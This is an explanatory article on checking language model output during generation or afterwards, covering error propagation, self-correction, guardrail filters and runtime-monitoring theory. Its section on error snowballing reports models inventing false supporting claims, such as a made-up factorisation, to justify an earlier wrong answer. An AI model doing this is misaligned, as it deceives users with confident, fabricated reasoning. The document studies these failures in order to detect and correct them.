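# Checking a language model's output during generation or after it is finished

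## What is checked, when, and what a failed check can change

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants, make mistakes even in text that reads well. Developers who build on them therefore often add a verifier, which checks the output and returns a result of pass, fail or undecided. A verifier can be, for example, a compiler, a document search or a second model. In interleaved verification, it checks parts of the output while the model is still generating, and the results can change what the model generates next. In post hoc verification, it checks the output only after the model has finished. Both methods are applied while the model is in use and leave the model itself unchanged.

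### How a model writes

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Calvin University's course notes describe the procedure that most current models follow: they generate one piece at a time, left to right, and predict each token from everything before it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, writes the probability of a whole output of L tokens as a product:

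$$Q(y_1, \dots, y_L \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} Q(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

X is the user's request and y_{<t} is the prefix, the tokens generated so far. The formula does not mark a prefix as right or wrong, so if token 40 is a false number, token 41 depends on it in the same way it would depend on a correct one.

This is why the timing of a check matters. A verifier that catches the wrong number immediately can give the model a better prefix to continue from, whereas one that runs at the end has to deal with both the number and anything the model has built on it. Majumdar proves that an infallible verifier that periodically repairs the text limits how much error accumulates during generation. The proof shows the potential benefit, but real verifiers make mistakes, so it doesn't predict how much a given system will gain.

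Diffusion language models start from a row of masked positions and fill them in without going strictly left to right, so unfinished text may have gaps in the middle. The method in *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) provisionally fills those gaps with the model's likely choices, then runs a grammar parser on the resulting prefixes.

When a model writes from left to right, an early error can make later sentences false even if their arithmetic is correct. For example, a model writes a twelve-sentence company report from a set of accounts. In sentence 1, it correctly gives revenue as €60 million. In sentence 2, it should give operating costs of €24 million, but it swaps the digits and writes €42 million. In sentence 5, it compares this with the previous year's €20 million and reports that costs rose 110 percent. In sentence 9, it reports that costs took up 70 percent of revenue. Both percentages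 are calculated correctly from €42 million, but the true figures are 20 and 40 percent.

### When, how much, and with what power

Anyone setting up a check must decide when it runs, how large a unit it examines, and what a failed check can change in the output. The literature often merges these decisions. For example, *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) treats "when verification occurs (at the outcome or process level)" as a single dimension. But the outcome and process levels differ in the unit examined. An outcome verifier judges the final answer, while a process verifier judges each step of the reasoning and can do so after the model has finished the solution. The survey itself describes systems that combine step scores into one estimate for a complete solution.

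If the unit being checked is the whole output, it can only be checked at the end. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) had models translate programs from C to Rust and from JavaScript to TypeScript, and paused generation at structural boundaries, the points where a statement, block or function ends. They chose these points because a compiler needs a structurally complete piece of code. They note that if the only unit is the whole program, their method reduces to ordinary checking at the end. Smaller units can be checked during generation or afterwards. For example, a developer can check each of the company report's twelve sentences as it appears, or go through them one by one once the report is finished.

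*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) tests the effect of letting a failed check change the output. A program picks equations out of a model's mathematical reasoning as the model writes, and tests numerically whether the two sides agree. If they don't, a controller discards everything after the faulty step, adds a short note giving the disagreement, and lets the model continue. For comparison, the team also let the model write without interruption and applied the same detection rule to the finished answers, recording failures without changing the text. With Qwen3-30B, an open model, the rule flagged 53 to 55 percent of answers in both conditions. Among flagged answers, accuracy was 10.2 percentage points higher when the check could intervene, and accuracy over all answers rose from 62.4 to 68.0 percent. Unflagged answers showed no measurable change in accuracy.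 The flagged answers were not the same individual answers in the two conditions, so this is a comparison between groups.

A rule that ran live but only wrote to a log would have changed no more than the replay did. Such a check is monitoring, and it does not meet the definition of interleaved verification no matter how early it runs.

Commercial filters can block text that fails a check, which does more than logging the failure but less than correcting the text. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers "guardrails" that scan a model's response while it streams to the user. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode holds back each chunk of text until the scan finishes. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background, so when it finds a violation it blocks later chunks, but the user already has the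 offending one. The two modes therefore differ in what a failed check can prevent, even though both run during generation and can scan chunks of the same size. Chunk size is a separate setting, with a default of 50 characters according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), and larger values result in fewer checks.

Some failures need to be stopped before they happen, because discarding text afterwards does not undo an action such as a refund. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) runs verifiers in parallel with a model's reasoning and interrupts only on a violation, but it holds "write" actions, such as a change to a customer's account, until the verifiers return a result.

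### What gives the verdict

A program is the verifier that needs the least computation when a rule covers what is being checked. Elimelech and colleagues' equation test takes 22 to 25 milliseconds of ordinary processor time and returns "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout". Only "fails" triggers an intervention. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, call such a program a gate and warn that it passes any error that its rule does not cover. For example, a gate that recomputes percentages would pass sentences 5 and 9 of the company report.

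A source lookup compares the text with evidence from outside it. Fact-checking systems such as SAFE and FActScore split a text into individual claims, retrieve evidence for each and judge the claim against it. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) consider these systems too slow to run during generation, because one sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. That holds for open-ended claims checked against the web, but finding one cost figure in a known set of accounts takes much less work.

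Obeso and colleagues trained a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations at each token and estimates the probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. Developers can use the scores only to highlight suspect words. In one experiment, the team instead halted generation when any token scored above a threshold, and the system answered "I don't know".

Another language model can also do the checking. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers that reason in writing about a complete candidate solution and then give a binary verdict. On some problems, a stronger verifier offered little advantage over a weak one.

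The model that wrote the text can also check it in a separate call. The model has the same knowledge in both calls, but *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the checking call's advantage to differences in the task. When checking, the model can compare several drafts that disagree, focus on one claim, look up a source for that claim, and follow a checklist drawn from earlier failures.

The table applies each kind of verifier to the company report, once when ten sentences are still unwritten and once at the end.

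| Verifier | Right after sentence 2 | On the finished report |
|---|---|---|
| Program that recomputes percentages | Undecided, as there is no percentage yet | Pass: 110 and 70 percent both follow from 42 |
| Lookup in the accounts | Fail: the accounts have 24 | Fail on sentence 2, with sentences 5 and 9 to rewrite as well |
| Trained scorer | A score for "42", which may or may not cross the threshold | Scores for the later figures too |
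| Another model, without the accounts | Probably undecided, with nothing to compare the figure with | May find a 110 percent rise suspicious, without being able to locate the cause |
| The same model, called again with the accounts | May catch the swap or repeat the misreading | The same, but with three figures that now agree with one another |

Running the program earlier would not catch the error, because the program's rule does not cover it. The lookup gives the right verdict on sentence 2 at either time, and only the amount of text to repair differs. The other model might do better at the end, because it then has more text to judge from. Computer scientists have studied whether an unfinished run of a program contains enough for a verdict, under the name of runtime monitoring, and the same question applies to an unfinished text.

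Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a fail verdict on something correct, and a miss is a pass or undecided verdict on something wrong. In an example from *The Future of Facts* (2026), a model raises a false alarm if it rejects "The capital of France is Paris" and makes a miss if it accepts London as the capital. An undecided verdict on an error counts as a miss because the error still goes through, as it does when the percentage program checks sentence 2.

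Setting the threshold to raise fewer false alarms means missing more errors. In long texts, Obeso and colleagues' best scorers caught about 70 percent of invented entities at a threshold that falsely flagged 10 percent of genuine ones. When they used the scores to make the model abstain, a meaningful reduction in false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff. If one candidate in ten is wrong, a verifier that passes everything is 90 percent accurate even though it catches no errors.

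### Checking whole drafts

The simplest way to act on a post hoc verdict is generate-and-test: produce a whole output, check it, and try again if it fails. In best-of-N, the model produces N whole outputs and the system keeps the one that the verifier ranks highest. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests that generates a large pool of candidate programs, then filters and clusters them. Post hoc checks can thus fully control what the user receives, but in these methods they select or reject entire drafts. If a lookup finds a wrong figure in the company report, the model rewrites all twelve sentences, including the nine that did not depend on that figure, and it can make new mistakes in those nine.

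More drafts help to the extent that their errors differ. If the model swaps digits at random, one of four reports will probably have the right costs. But if a badly scanned page makes 24 look like 42, all four may have the wrong ones. Cai and colleagues write more generally that additional sampling can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged.

Bhat and colleagues compared generate-and-test with checks on intermediate steps, using the same verifiers and allowing up to four attempts under each method. Accuracy was higher with step checks on maze problems (97.9 percent against 88.8), questions about spatial maps (85.3 against 74.8) and a code-writing benchmark (76.5 against 64.0). This is good evidence for the step-check method as a whole but weaker evidence about the effect of timing alone, because a single attempt with step checks could include up to five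 rounds of feedback, so the two methods did not have equal numbers of corrections.

### Techniques that resemble interleaved verification

Constrained decoding also acts on every token, but it prevents violations of a formal rule, so there is no failure to detect or repair. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as using such a rule, for example a grammar, to assign zero probability to every token that cannot legally continue the prefix, then sampling from the remaining tokens. This guarantees only what the rule expresses, which is usually the form of the text. A rule could require sentence 2 to contain an amount in euros, but both €42 million and €24 million would satisfy it.

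Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to names by updating the list of permitted references while the model writes, so that code cannot mention an undeclared variable or a nonexistent database column. This raised the share of database queries that returned the right result from 76 to 100 percent. A similar list for the company report could restrict amounts to those in the accounts. That would rule out 42, unless that figure appears elsewhere in the accounts, but it would still allow 20, last year's cost.

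Having a model reread its own work without new evidence is a less dependable safeguard. Cai and colleagues collect results in which GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent after it reconsidered its answers. On block-stacking puzzles, its accuracy rose from 40 to 55 percent, but feedback from a sound external verifier raised it to 87 percent. One cause may be that the model wrote the text itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a "blind spot" averaging 64.5 percent for errors that models leave in their own output but can correct when someone else presents them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that appending the word "Wait" reduces that rate by 89.3 percent, so models seem to have the ability to correct these errors but not use it.

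Afoud and Wu distinguish verification from rereading by two conditions: a separate component must give the verdict, and a controller must enforce it. The same model can do the checking, since the separate component may be another call with restricted input. A sentence such as "let me double-check that" in the middle of an answer meets neither condition. It adds tokens to the prefix, and the model may carry on as before.

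Developers can also use similar judgments as step-by-step rewards in training. They train a process reward model to score individual reasoning steps, and can then use those scores to adjust the language model's parameters. The same scorer can later act as a verifier when the model is in use. Training with the scores slightly affects every future output, while the verifier affects only the output it checks. According to Elimelech and colleagues, both are useful because improvements in training do not ensure that each new response is correct. A model trained this way may swap digits less often, but someone still has to compare the 42 with the accounts.

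## How an early error affects the text that follows

The argument for checking a text while the model is still writing it has three premises: later text builds on earlier errors, models seldom recover from an error without help, and errors become harder to detect as the text grows. If later text didn't build on an error, fixing it at the end would take no more work than fixing it immediately. If models usually corrected themselves, most interruptions would waste time. If errors stayed equally easy to detect, a final check could still find them, though it would leave more text to rewrite. The evidence for the first premise is strong. The second holds for errors that have already persisted for a while, and the third has less support than its best-known experiment suggests.

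### Multiplying the accuracy of single steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and an output needs n steps, then all n steps succeed with probability

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps correct}) = p^n$$

At 99 percent per step, an output of 100 steps is free of errors only 37 percent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give H, the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s:

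$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99 percent accuracy per step has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy has the same chance of completing about 693. Sinha and colleagues state that this formula assumes step accuracy is constant, steps are independent, and the model never corrects an error. They offer the formula as an intuition, and their own experiments contradict it.

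The true success rate can be much lower or much higher than p^n when errors are uneven across steps or depend on one another. For a model that averages 99 percent accuracy per step on a 100-step task, the formula gives a success rate of 37 percent. A model that always fails at the same step and gets the other 99 right has that average and never completes the task. A model that gets every step right in 99 runs out of 100 and every step wrong in the remaining run has the same average and completes the task 99 percent of the time.

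In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a pattern close to that of a model that always fails at one step. They used Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places in (n+1)² − 1 moves. The model made each move in a separate call, given only the full solution strategy and the current position. Most moves had error rates near zero, but on the larger puzzles a few had error rates above 50 percent. Voting among repeated samples didn't help with those moves, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer. The hard moves differed from model to model.

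If a language model sometimes corrects a wrong step, p^n errs in the other direction and underestimates the chance that the final output is correct. The simplest probability model that allows for correction has two states, one in which the text so far is sound and one in which it contains an uncorrected error, with some chance of moving either way at each step. So p^n explains why long outputs are difficult to get right, but it can't predict how many failures a check would prevent.

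### Carried-over errors and new ones

An early error can lead to further errors in two ways. Later text can reuse it, as when the company report calculates a 110 percent rise from the incorrect figure of €42 million. The error can also make unrelated mistakes more likely, such as misreading the number of employees after misreading the costs.

A model can reuse an early error in its later work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a 2026 paper, describes this in agents, which are models that work through a long task using tools. In its examples, an intermediate table has a missing filter or a wrong ID, and the agent treats the table as correct in later steps. The final result can then be internally consistent but still wrong.

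In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that models also make new false claims to fit an error. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models almost always answered "yes" or "no" first and explained afterwards. When the answer was wrong, the explanation supported it with a false claim. GPT-4, for example, said that 9,677 is not prime and then claimed that it equals 13 × 745.

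The team then asked about these claims in a new session that didn't include the original answer. GPT-4 recognised 87 percent of its false claims as false, and ChatGPT recognised 67 percent, so the models had often written claims they were able to reject. But Zhang and colleagues scored this only on false claims, so the figures don't measure how often the models would wrongly reject true ones. Asking whether 13 divides 9,677 is also easier than asking whether 9,677 is prime.

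This experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used questions that models tend to get wrong when they answer before reasoning, and current reasoning models reason first by default. When the team asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate fell to zero on senators, at most 10 percent on primes and at most 30 percent on flights. However, about 95 percent of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained snowballed claims.

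Sinha and colleagues tested for new errors more directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, it would have taken about 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

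To find out why the models became less accurate over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, of which a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone accounted for some of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect with a correct history. But accuracy fell in both large and small models as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations will tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

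Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer showed no such decline, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team suggests that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for correct answers over likely continuations. It also suggests that they may approach each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is removed from the history. Deleting the history helped the non-reasoning models too, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to verify their answers only partly helped.

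This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that reasoning models are unaffected by early errors. The test scores each addition separately, whether or not the previous total was right, but a correct addition to a wrong total still gives a wrong total. The test also concerns answers from earlier turns, whereas within a single piece of reasoning all the earlier steps remain in the model's context.

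An error at the start of a reasoning model's text can greatly reduce its accuracy. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, took the concluding summaries of correct solutions to competition mathematics problems and removed the sentences that gave away the answer. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it remained in the text. Two reasoning models then continued from each version as if it were their own first step. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was 94.8 percent with the first version and 28.5 percent with the second. Qwen3-8B scored 71.4 percent and 37.0 percent.

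The altered text was nearly a whole solution, so an ordinary early error probably does less harm. Liao and colleagues built a separate benchmark of faulty first steps, on which the largest drop among eight models was 11.4 percent.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, cut off model-written solutions at various points and had a small reasoning model continue them. On 131 problems, the small model averaged 50.3 percent accuracy when starting from scratch, 38.3 percent when starting from the first 30 percent of a failed solution, and 70.3 percent when starting from the first 30 percent of a correct one. Pushkin and Abbé saw the same benefit from a correct start in their puzzle, where GPT-5.2 usually stayed accurate for the rest of a sequence if it got the first move right. A check that ensures a correct beginning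 may therefore also make the text that follows more accurate.

### How far an error reaches

Some errors affect only the words around them, while others affect the whole text. Majumdar tries to use this difference to prove a theorem about how quickly long outputs fail.

The theory starts with drift, which is the distance between the prefix a model has generated and the matching part of a reference output. The measure of distance depends on the task, and for code it could be the number of failed tests. An output is acceptable if its final distance stays within a tolerance η. Drift uses up part of this tolerance, so a token that would have been harmless after a clean prefix can push a drifted output over the limit. Majumdar writes g_t for the probability of such a token at step t, and G_L for the sum of these probabilities over an output of L tokens. The proof then bounds F, the probability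 of an acceptable output:

$$F \le \gamma(L)\, e^{-\epsilon L/2}, \qquad \gamma(L) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-G_L}\right]}$$

Here ε is the minimum probability, at every step, of a token that ruins the output by itself. The factor γ(L) is the additional loss from drift. The proposition gives the stronger exponent εL, but the proof supports only εL/2.

How much drift matters depends on how strongly the parts of the text are connected. Majumdar describes these connections with a dependency kernel, a table with one entry for every pair of positions t and t′:

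$$K_Y(t,t') = I\left(y_t;\, y_{t'} \mid \text{all other tokens},\, X\right)$$

Each entry is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much one token would tell a reader about the other if the reader already knew the request X and the rest of the text. Majumdar assumes that g_t is roughly proportional to the total of the entries linking position t to earlier wrong tokens, and compares two cases. In the local case, entries are zero for tokens more than w positions apart. In the long-range case, every pair has an entry of at least κ/L, where κ is a positive constant. The results are:

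$$\text{local: } \gamma(L) \ge e^{-c_1 L} \qquad\qquad \text{long-range: } \gamma(L) \le 2e^{-c_2 L}$$

Majumdar's bounds don't establish the conclusion that code withstands early errors better than poetry does, though it may be true. Under the local bound, γ falls no faster than a certain exponential, and under the long-range bound, it falls at least as fast as another. The same exponential decay can satisfy both. The bounds would separate the two cases only if c₁ were smaller than c₂, and both depend on error rates and kernel sizes that the paper doesn't measure. The local bound also adds little on its own because, as Majumdar notes, γ can never fall faster than exponentially.

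In fact, local dependence can force exponential decay too. Suppose that each token's kernel entry with its neighbour is at least k, where k is above zero. The proof already assumes that each token goes wrong with probability at least π, and that g_t is at least a constant a times the relevant kernel total. Each wrong token before the last then adds at least ak to G_L, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-G_L}\right] \le \exp\left(-(1-e^{-ak})\,\pi\,(L-1)\right)$$

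This has the same exponential form as the long-range result, so the two cases differ in their constants. Finding out which is worse would require measurements.

The kernel is still useful for thinking about repair, since an error that affects only nearby text leaves less to rewrite. But many outputs fit neither case. In the company report, the wrong cost figure affects sentences 5 and 9 but not most of the others. Similarly, a faulty definition at the top of a program affects every later line that uses it. Majumdar acknowledges such scattered links in code, although the local theorem requires them to be zero. The paper's measurements also use ordinary mutual information as a substitute for conditional mutual information, over stretches of only 32 tokens.

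The theory also can't test whether models recover from an early error, because it assumes that adding text never brings an output closer to the reference.

### Whether models recover without help

The results of recovery experiments depend heavily on where the error came from. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning. On school mathematics problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases without correcting the reasoning. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error openly, doing so in 42.7 percent of the school problems and 81.9 percent of a harder set.

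When the models' own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was almost always wrong too. Phan and colleagues report that one model recovered from wrong reasoning to give a correct answer in 1.9 percent of all problems, and that the share was below 1 percent in every other case. The totals include the many problems that the model solved correctly from the start. Among only the cases with wrong reasoning, their counts give recovery rates between 0 and about 11 percent, still far below the rates for inserted errors.

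The blind spot in *Self-Correction Bench* reflects a similar contrast. The formula for it is:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's output}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate is lower for errors in its own text than for the same errors in a user's message. If a model recovers from 30 percent of errors in its own text and 60 percent in a user's message, its blind spot is 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4 percent. One proposed explanation is that training examples rarely show a writer correcting an error. Training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0 percent.

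Those tests used inserted errors. When *Self-Correction Bench* presented models with mistakes that they had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of them, even though the mistakes now appeared to come from the user. This is probably because an inserted error clashes with what the model would have written, while the model's own error may come from a misunderstanding that also affects its judgment. High recovery rates for inserted errors are therefore weak evidence of how well models correct their own errors. The same is true of the results in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), which measures recovery after a second model has altered the first 100 tokens of a solution.

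A more accurate model does not necessarily correct a larger share of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66 percent of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8 percent of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94 percent correctly and fixed only 16.7 percent of its errors. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors.

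Timing also affects the chance of recovery. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B to competition problems, cut each at ten evenly spaced points, and generated 16 continuations from every cut. In the examples they show, continuations from early cuts often reached a correct answer, but the success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. If a check runs after such a drop, letting the model continue will seldom lead to a correct answer.

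Jeon and colleagues also found that adding "Wait" or an instruction to the model's own text hardly changed the success rate, while putting the same words in a new user message raised it substantially. *Self-Correction Bench* found a large effect from "Wait", but it tested non-reasoning models on inserted errors, whereas Jeon and colleagues tested reasoning models on their own failed solutions. Reasoning models also write words like "Wait" often without being prompted.

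Training can help a model recover from an early error. Kim and colleagues trained their small model to continue from failed solutions. Before this training, starting from the first 30 percent of a failed solution lowered the model's score by 12.0 percentage points. Afterward, it lowered the score by 3.3 or 6.5 points, depending on the version of the method. Correct beginnings also helped the trained models less, raising their scores by about 12 points compared with 20 before, so training had made them more likely to depart from earlier text whether or not it was right.

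Hiding earlier text from the model has a similar drawback. It can prevent self-conditioning, but it also removes the information the model would need to detect a mistake. When Pushkin and Abbé had their models make each puzzle move in isolation, a wrong position became the starting point for every later move, and no later call included the information needed to detect the error.

Most of these experiments start from errors that the model had failed to fix. Jeon and colleagues and Kim and colleagues cut up failed solutions, and the natural errors in *Self-Correction Bench* are uncorrected by definition. A model that immediately fixed nine errors out of ten would still do poorly in such tests, because they would include only the tenth. So the evidence supports a narrower version of the second premise, that models seldom recover from errors that have persisted for a while. That favours waiting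 briefly before intervening, in case the model corrects itself, but not waiting until the end.

### Whether errors become harder to find

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) tests the third premise most directly. Singh and Pawar built a chain of four AI agents to answer questions about company accounts. A researcher extracts figures from official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Each later agent sees only the previous agent's text, so the reviewer has no access to the filings.

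The team inserted 346 errors across 140 questions, all immediately after the researcher's stage. They changed amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then examined the output of every stage. GPT-4o judged whether the figures were plausible without seeing any source documents, and a program compared figures with reference values.

| Output of | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the program detected | Errors at least one detected |
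|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection clearly falls, but not all of the decline means that errors became harder to recognise. The percentages are shares of all 346 errors, including any that the writer left out of the short report. A detector can't find an omitted figure, and the omitted figure may do no harm. In a later experiment without checks, only 65.9 percent of the wrong figures remained in the writer's text. That experiment used a different model for the agents, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but omission could explain much of the decline. Some errors may also have survived in another form, such as a ratio calculated from a wrong amount, which a search for the original figure would miss.

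The later experiment compared three versions of the chain: one with no check, one with a check after the last agent, and one with a check at each of the three handoffs between agents. In each check, a program compared figures with reference values. At the handoffs, the program also added a correction for the next agent.

| Outcome | No check | End check | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
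| Inserted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (out of 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar's experiment shows that detection with correction works much better than detection without it. They conclude that timing matters more than method, but their design does not isolate timing as they say it does. No agent came after the end check to correct the errors it detected, so it could not improve the report, and the 2.3-point difference from no check is presumably chance. A fair test of timing would also have let the end check send the report back for correction. The detection program found 67.1 percent of the errors in the reviewer's output in the first experiment, so such a check would have had many errors to send back.

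Two features of the experiment also favour early checks. Every error entered just before the first handoff, so the sample contains no mistakes by the analyst or the writer, which a check at that handoff could not catch. And the program had reference values to check against, while a developer would have to find the right figures in the source documents.

The handoff checks also led to gaps in some reports. In 87 of the 266 cases where the checks caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent didn't use the correction. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score mainly to these gaps. The score measured consistency, not accuracy, so a fluent report with a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

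The three handoff checks (called "gates") detected 75.4, 51.7 and 10.7 percent of errors, respectively. Singh and Pawar interpret the decline as evidence that errors become almost impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative. They multiply the shares of errors that each check missed to predict that 10.6 percent will survive, but they measured 16.2 percent.

That multiplication would make sense only if each rate covered just the errors that earlier gates had missed, and the totals show that it doesn't. The first gate caught 261 of the 346 errors, leaving 85. If the second had caught 51.7 percent of those, it would have added about 44. But all three gates together caught 266, so the second and third added only five. Most of what the second gate flagged must have been errors that the first had already flagged and that were still in the text.

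The third gate's low rate has a similar explanation. The gate detected 37 of the original 346 errors, or 10.7 percent, but by then only 24.6 percent of the wrong figures, or about 85, were still in the text. If all 37 were among them, the gate detected about 44 percent of the errors it could have found. In the first experiment, where no gates had removed anything, the detection program found 65.0 percent of all the errors at the same stage. The third gate's rate is therefore low mostly because the earlier gates had already removed most of the errors, and those that remained may have been unusually hard to catch. Some evidence probably faded too. Running the third gate alone would show how much, but Singh and Pawar don't report such a test.

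Later text can also make an error easier to notice. In Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle, a wrong move can lead to a contradiction a few moves later. They therefore had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever its samples for the next move disagreed, so that it had a chance to reconsider. Looking ahead slightly reduced o4-mini's average accuracy per move but improved its accuracy on the hardest moves. With the full method, o4-mini solved puzzles of up to 195 moves, whereas making each move in isolation failed on puzzles longer than 143 moves.

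Longer text is more clearly a problem when a verifier has to find where an error began. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify the step at which an agent's work went wrong. The highest accuracy was 63.2 percent on short scientific tasks and 26.8 percent on long software tasks. The models' answers were often close to the right step. Counting answers within three steps as correct raised GPT-5.5's score on the software tasks from 21.9 to 48.7 percent. The two kinds of task differ in more than length, but *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found a similar effect within its datasets. On the longest quarter of runs, models lost more accuracy in finding the first error than in judging individual steps.

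*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that the models it tested could judge whether a whole run had succeeded much more easily than they could locate where it went wrong. A verifier at the end of a long output may therefore detect an error without identifying where the model should start again.

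## What can be judged from an unfinished output

A verifier that checks early has less text to search for errors, but also less to judge from. It can judge some requirements from a single sentence, while others depend on everything that follows. Runtime monitoring, the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run, defines this difference exactly. A monitor reads a trace, the growing sequence of events that a system produces, and returns a verdict after each event. In a language model's output, the events can be tokens or sentences, and the trace so far is the prefix.

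### Verdicts on a growing trace

Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues (2018), in *Monitoring Data Minimisation*, treat a requirement φ as the set of all traces that meet it. For a prefix σ, their monitor considers every possible continuation σ′:

$$M_\varphi(\sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } \sigma\sigma' \in \varphi \text{ for every } \sigma' \\ \text{fail} & \text{if } \sigma\sigma' \notin \varphi \text{ for every } \sigma' \\ \text{undecided} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

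A prefix that passes is called a good prefix, and one that fails is called a bad prefix. Both verdicts are permanent, because every continuation of a longer prefix is also a continuation of the shorter one it began with. After a fail, adding more text can't fix the output, so the model has to delete something. Bhat and colleagues' interwhen also uses rules with three possible values.

How soon a verdict can come depends on the requirement. The standard classes of requirement are defined for traces that never end, such as the activity of a server that runs indefinitely. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines a safety property as a requirement for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. An example is "The system never enters a bad state", which is violated for good once a bad state occurs. For a co-safety property, such as "The system eventually reaches a good state", every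 trace that meets the requirement has a good prefix. A requirement is monitorable if every prefix has at least one finite extension that is good or bad, so that a verdict always remains possible.

All safety properties are monitorable. To prove this, let u be any prefix. If every endless continuation of u meets the requirement, u is already good. Otherwise, some endless trace that starts with u violates the requirement, and by the definition of safety this trace has a bad prefix x. If x is longer than u, it is a finite extension of u that gets a fail. If x is not longer than u, u starts with a bad prefix and is also bad. This is Bollig's proof with one case added, because the original omits prefixes that are already good. Exchanging "good" and "bad" gives the proof for co-safety properties.

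A monitor may never reach a verdict, even on a monitorable requirement. If a system never enters a bad state, its monitor can't rule one out, because the bad state could always come next. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes monitorability as a spectrum, in which weaker guarantees allow developers to monitor more requirements.

The requirement "every request eventually gets an answer" is not monitorable on endless traces. Any finite prefix can be followed by an endless series of answers, which satisfies the requirement, or by an endless series of unanswered requests, which violates it, so no prefix is good or bad. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) uses this argument to show that no monitor is useful for the requirement. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) points out that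 detecting that a request never gets an answer would require observing an infinite sequence.

Two papers propose ways to deal with such requirements. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) has the monitor detect when no further event could produce a verdict, and then stop to save resources. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) replaces the undecided verdict with a prediction and a confidence score. The method guarantees that the prediction eventually becomes correct and that confidence then grows without limit. This guarantee is of little use for a short text, which may end before the prediction becomes correct.

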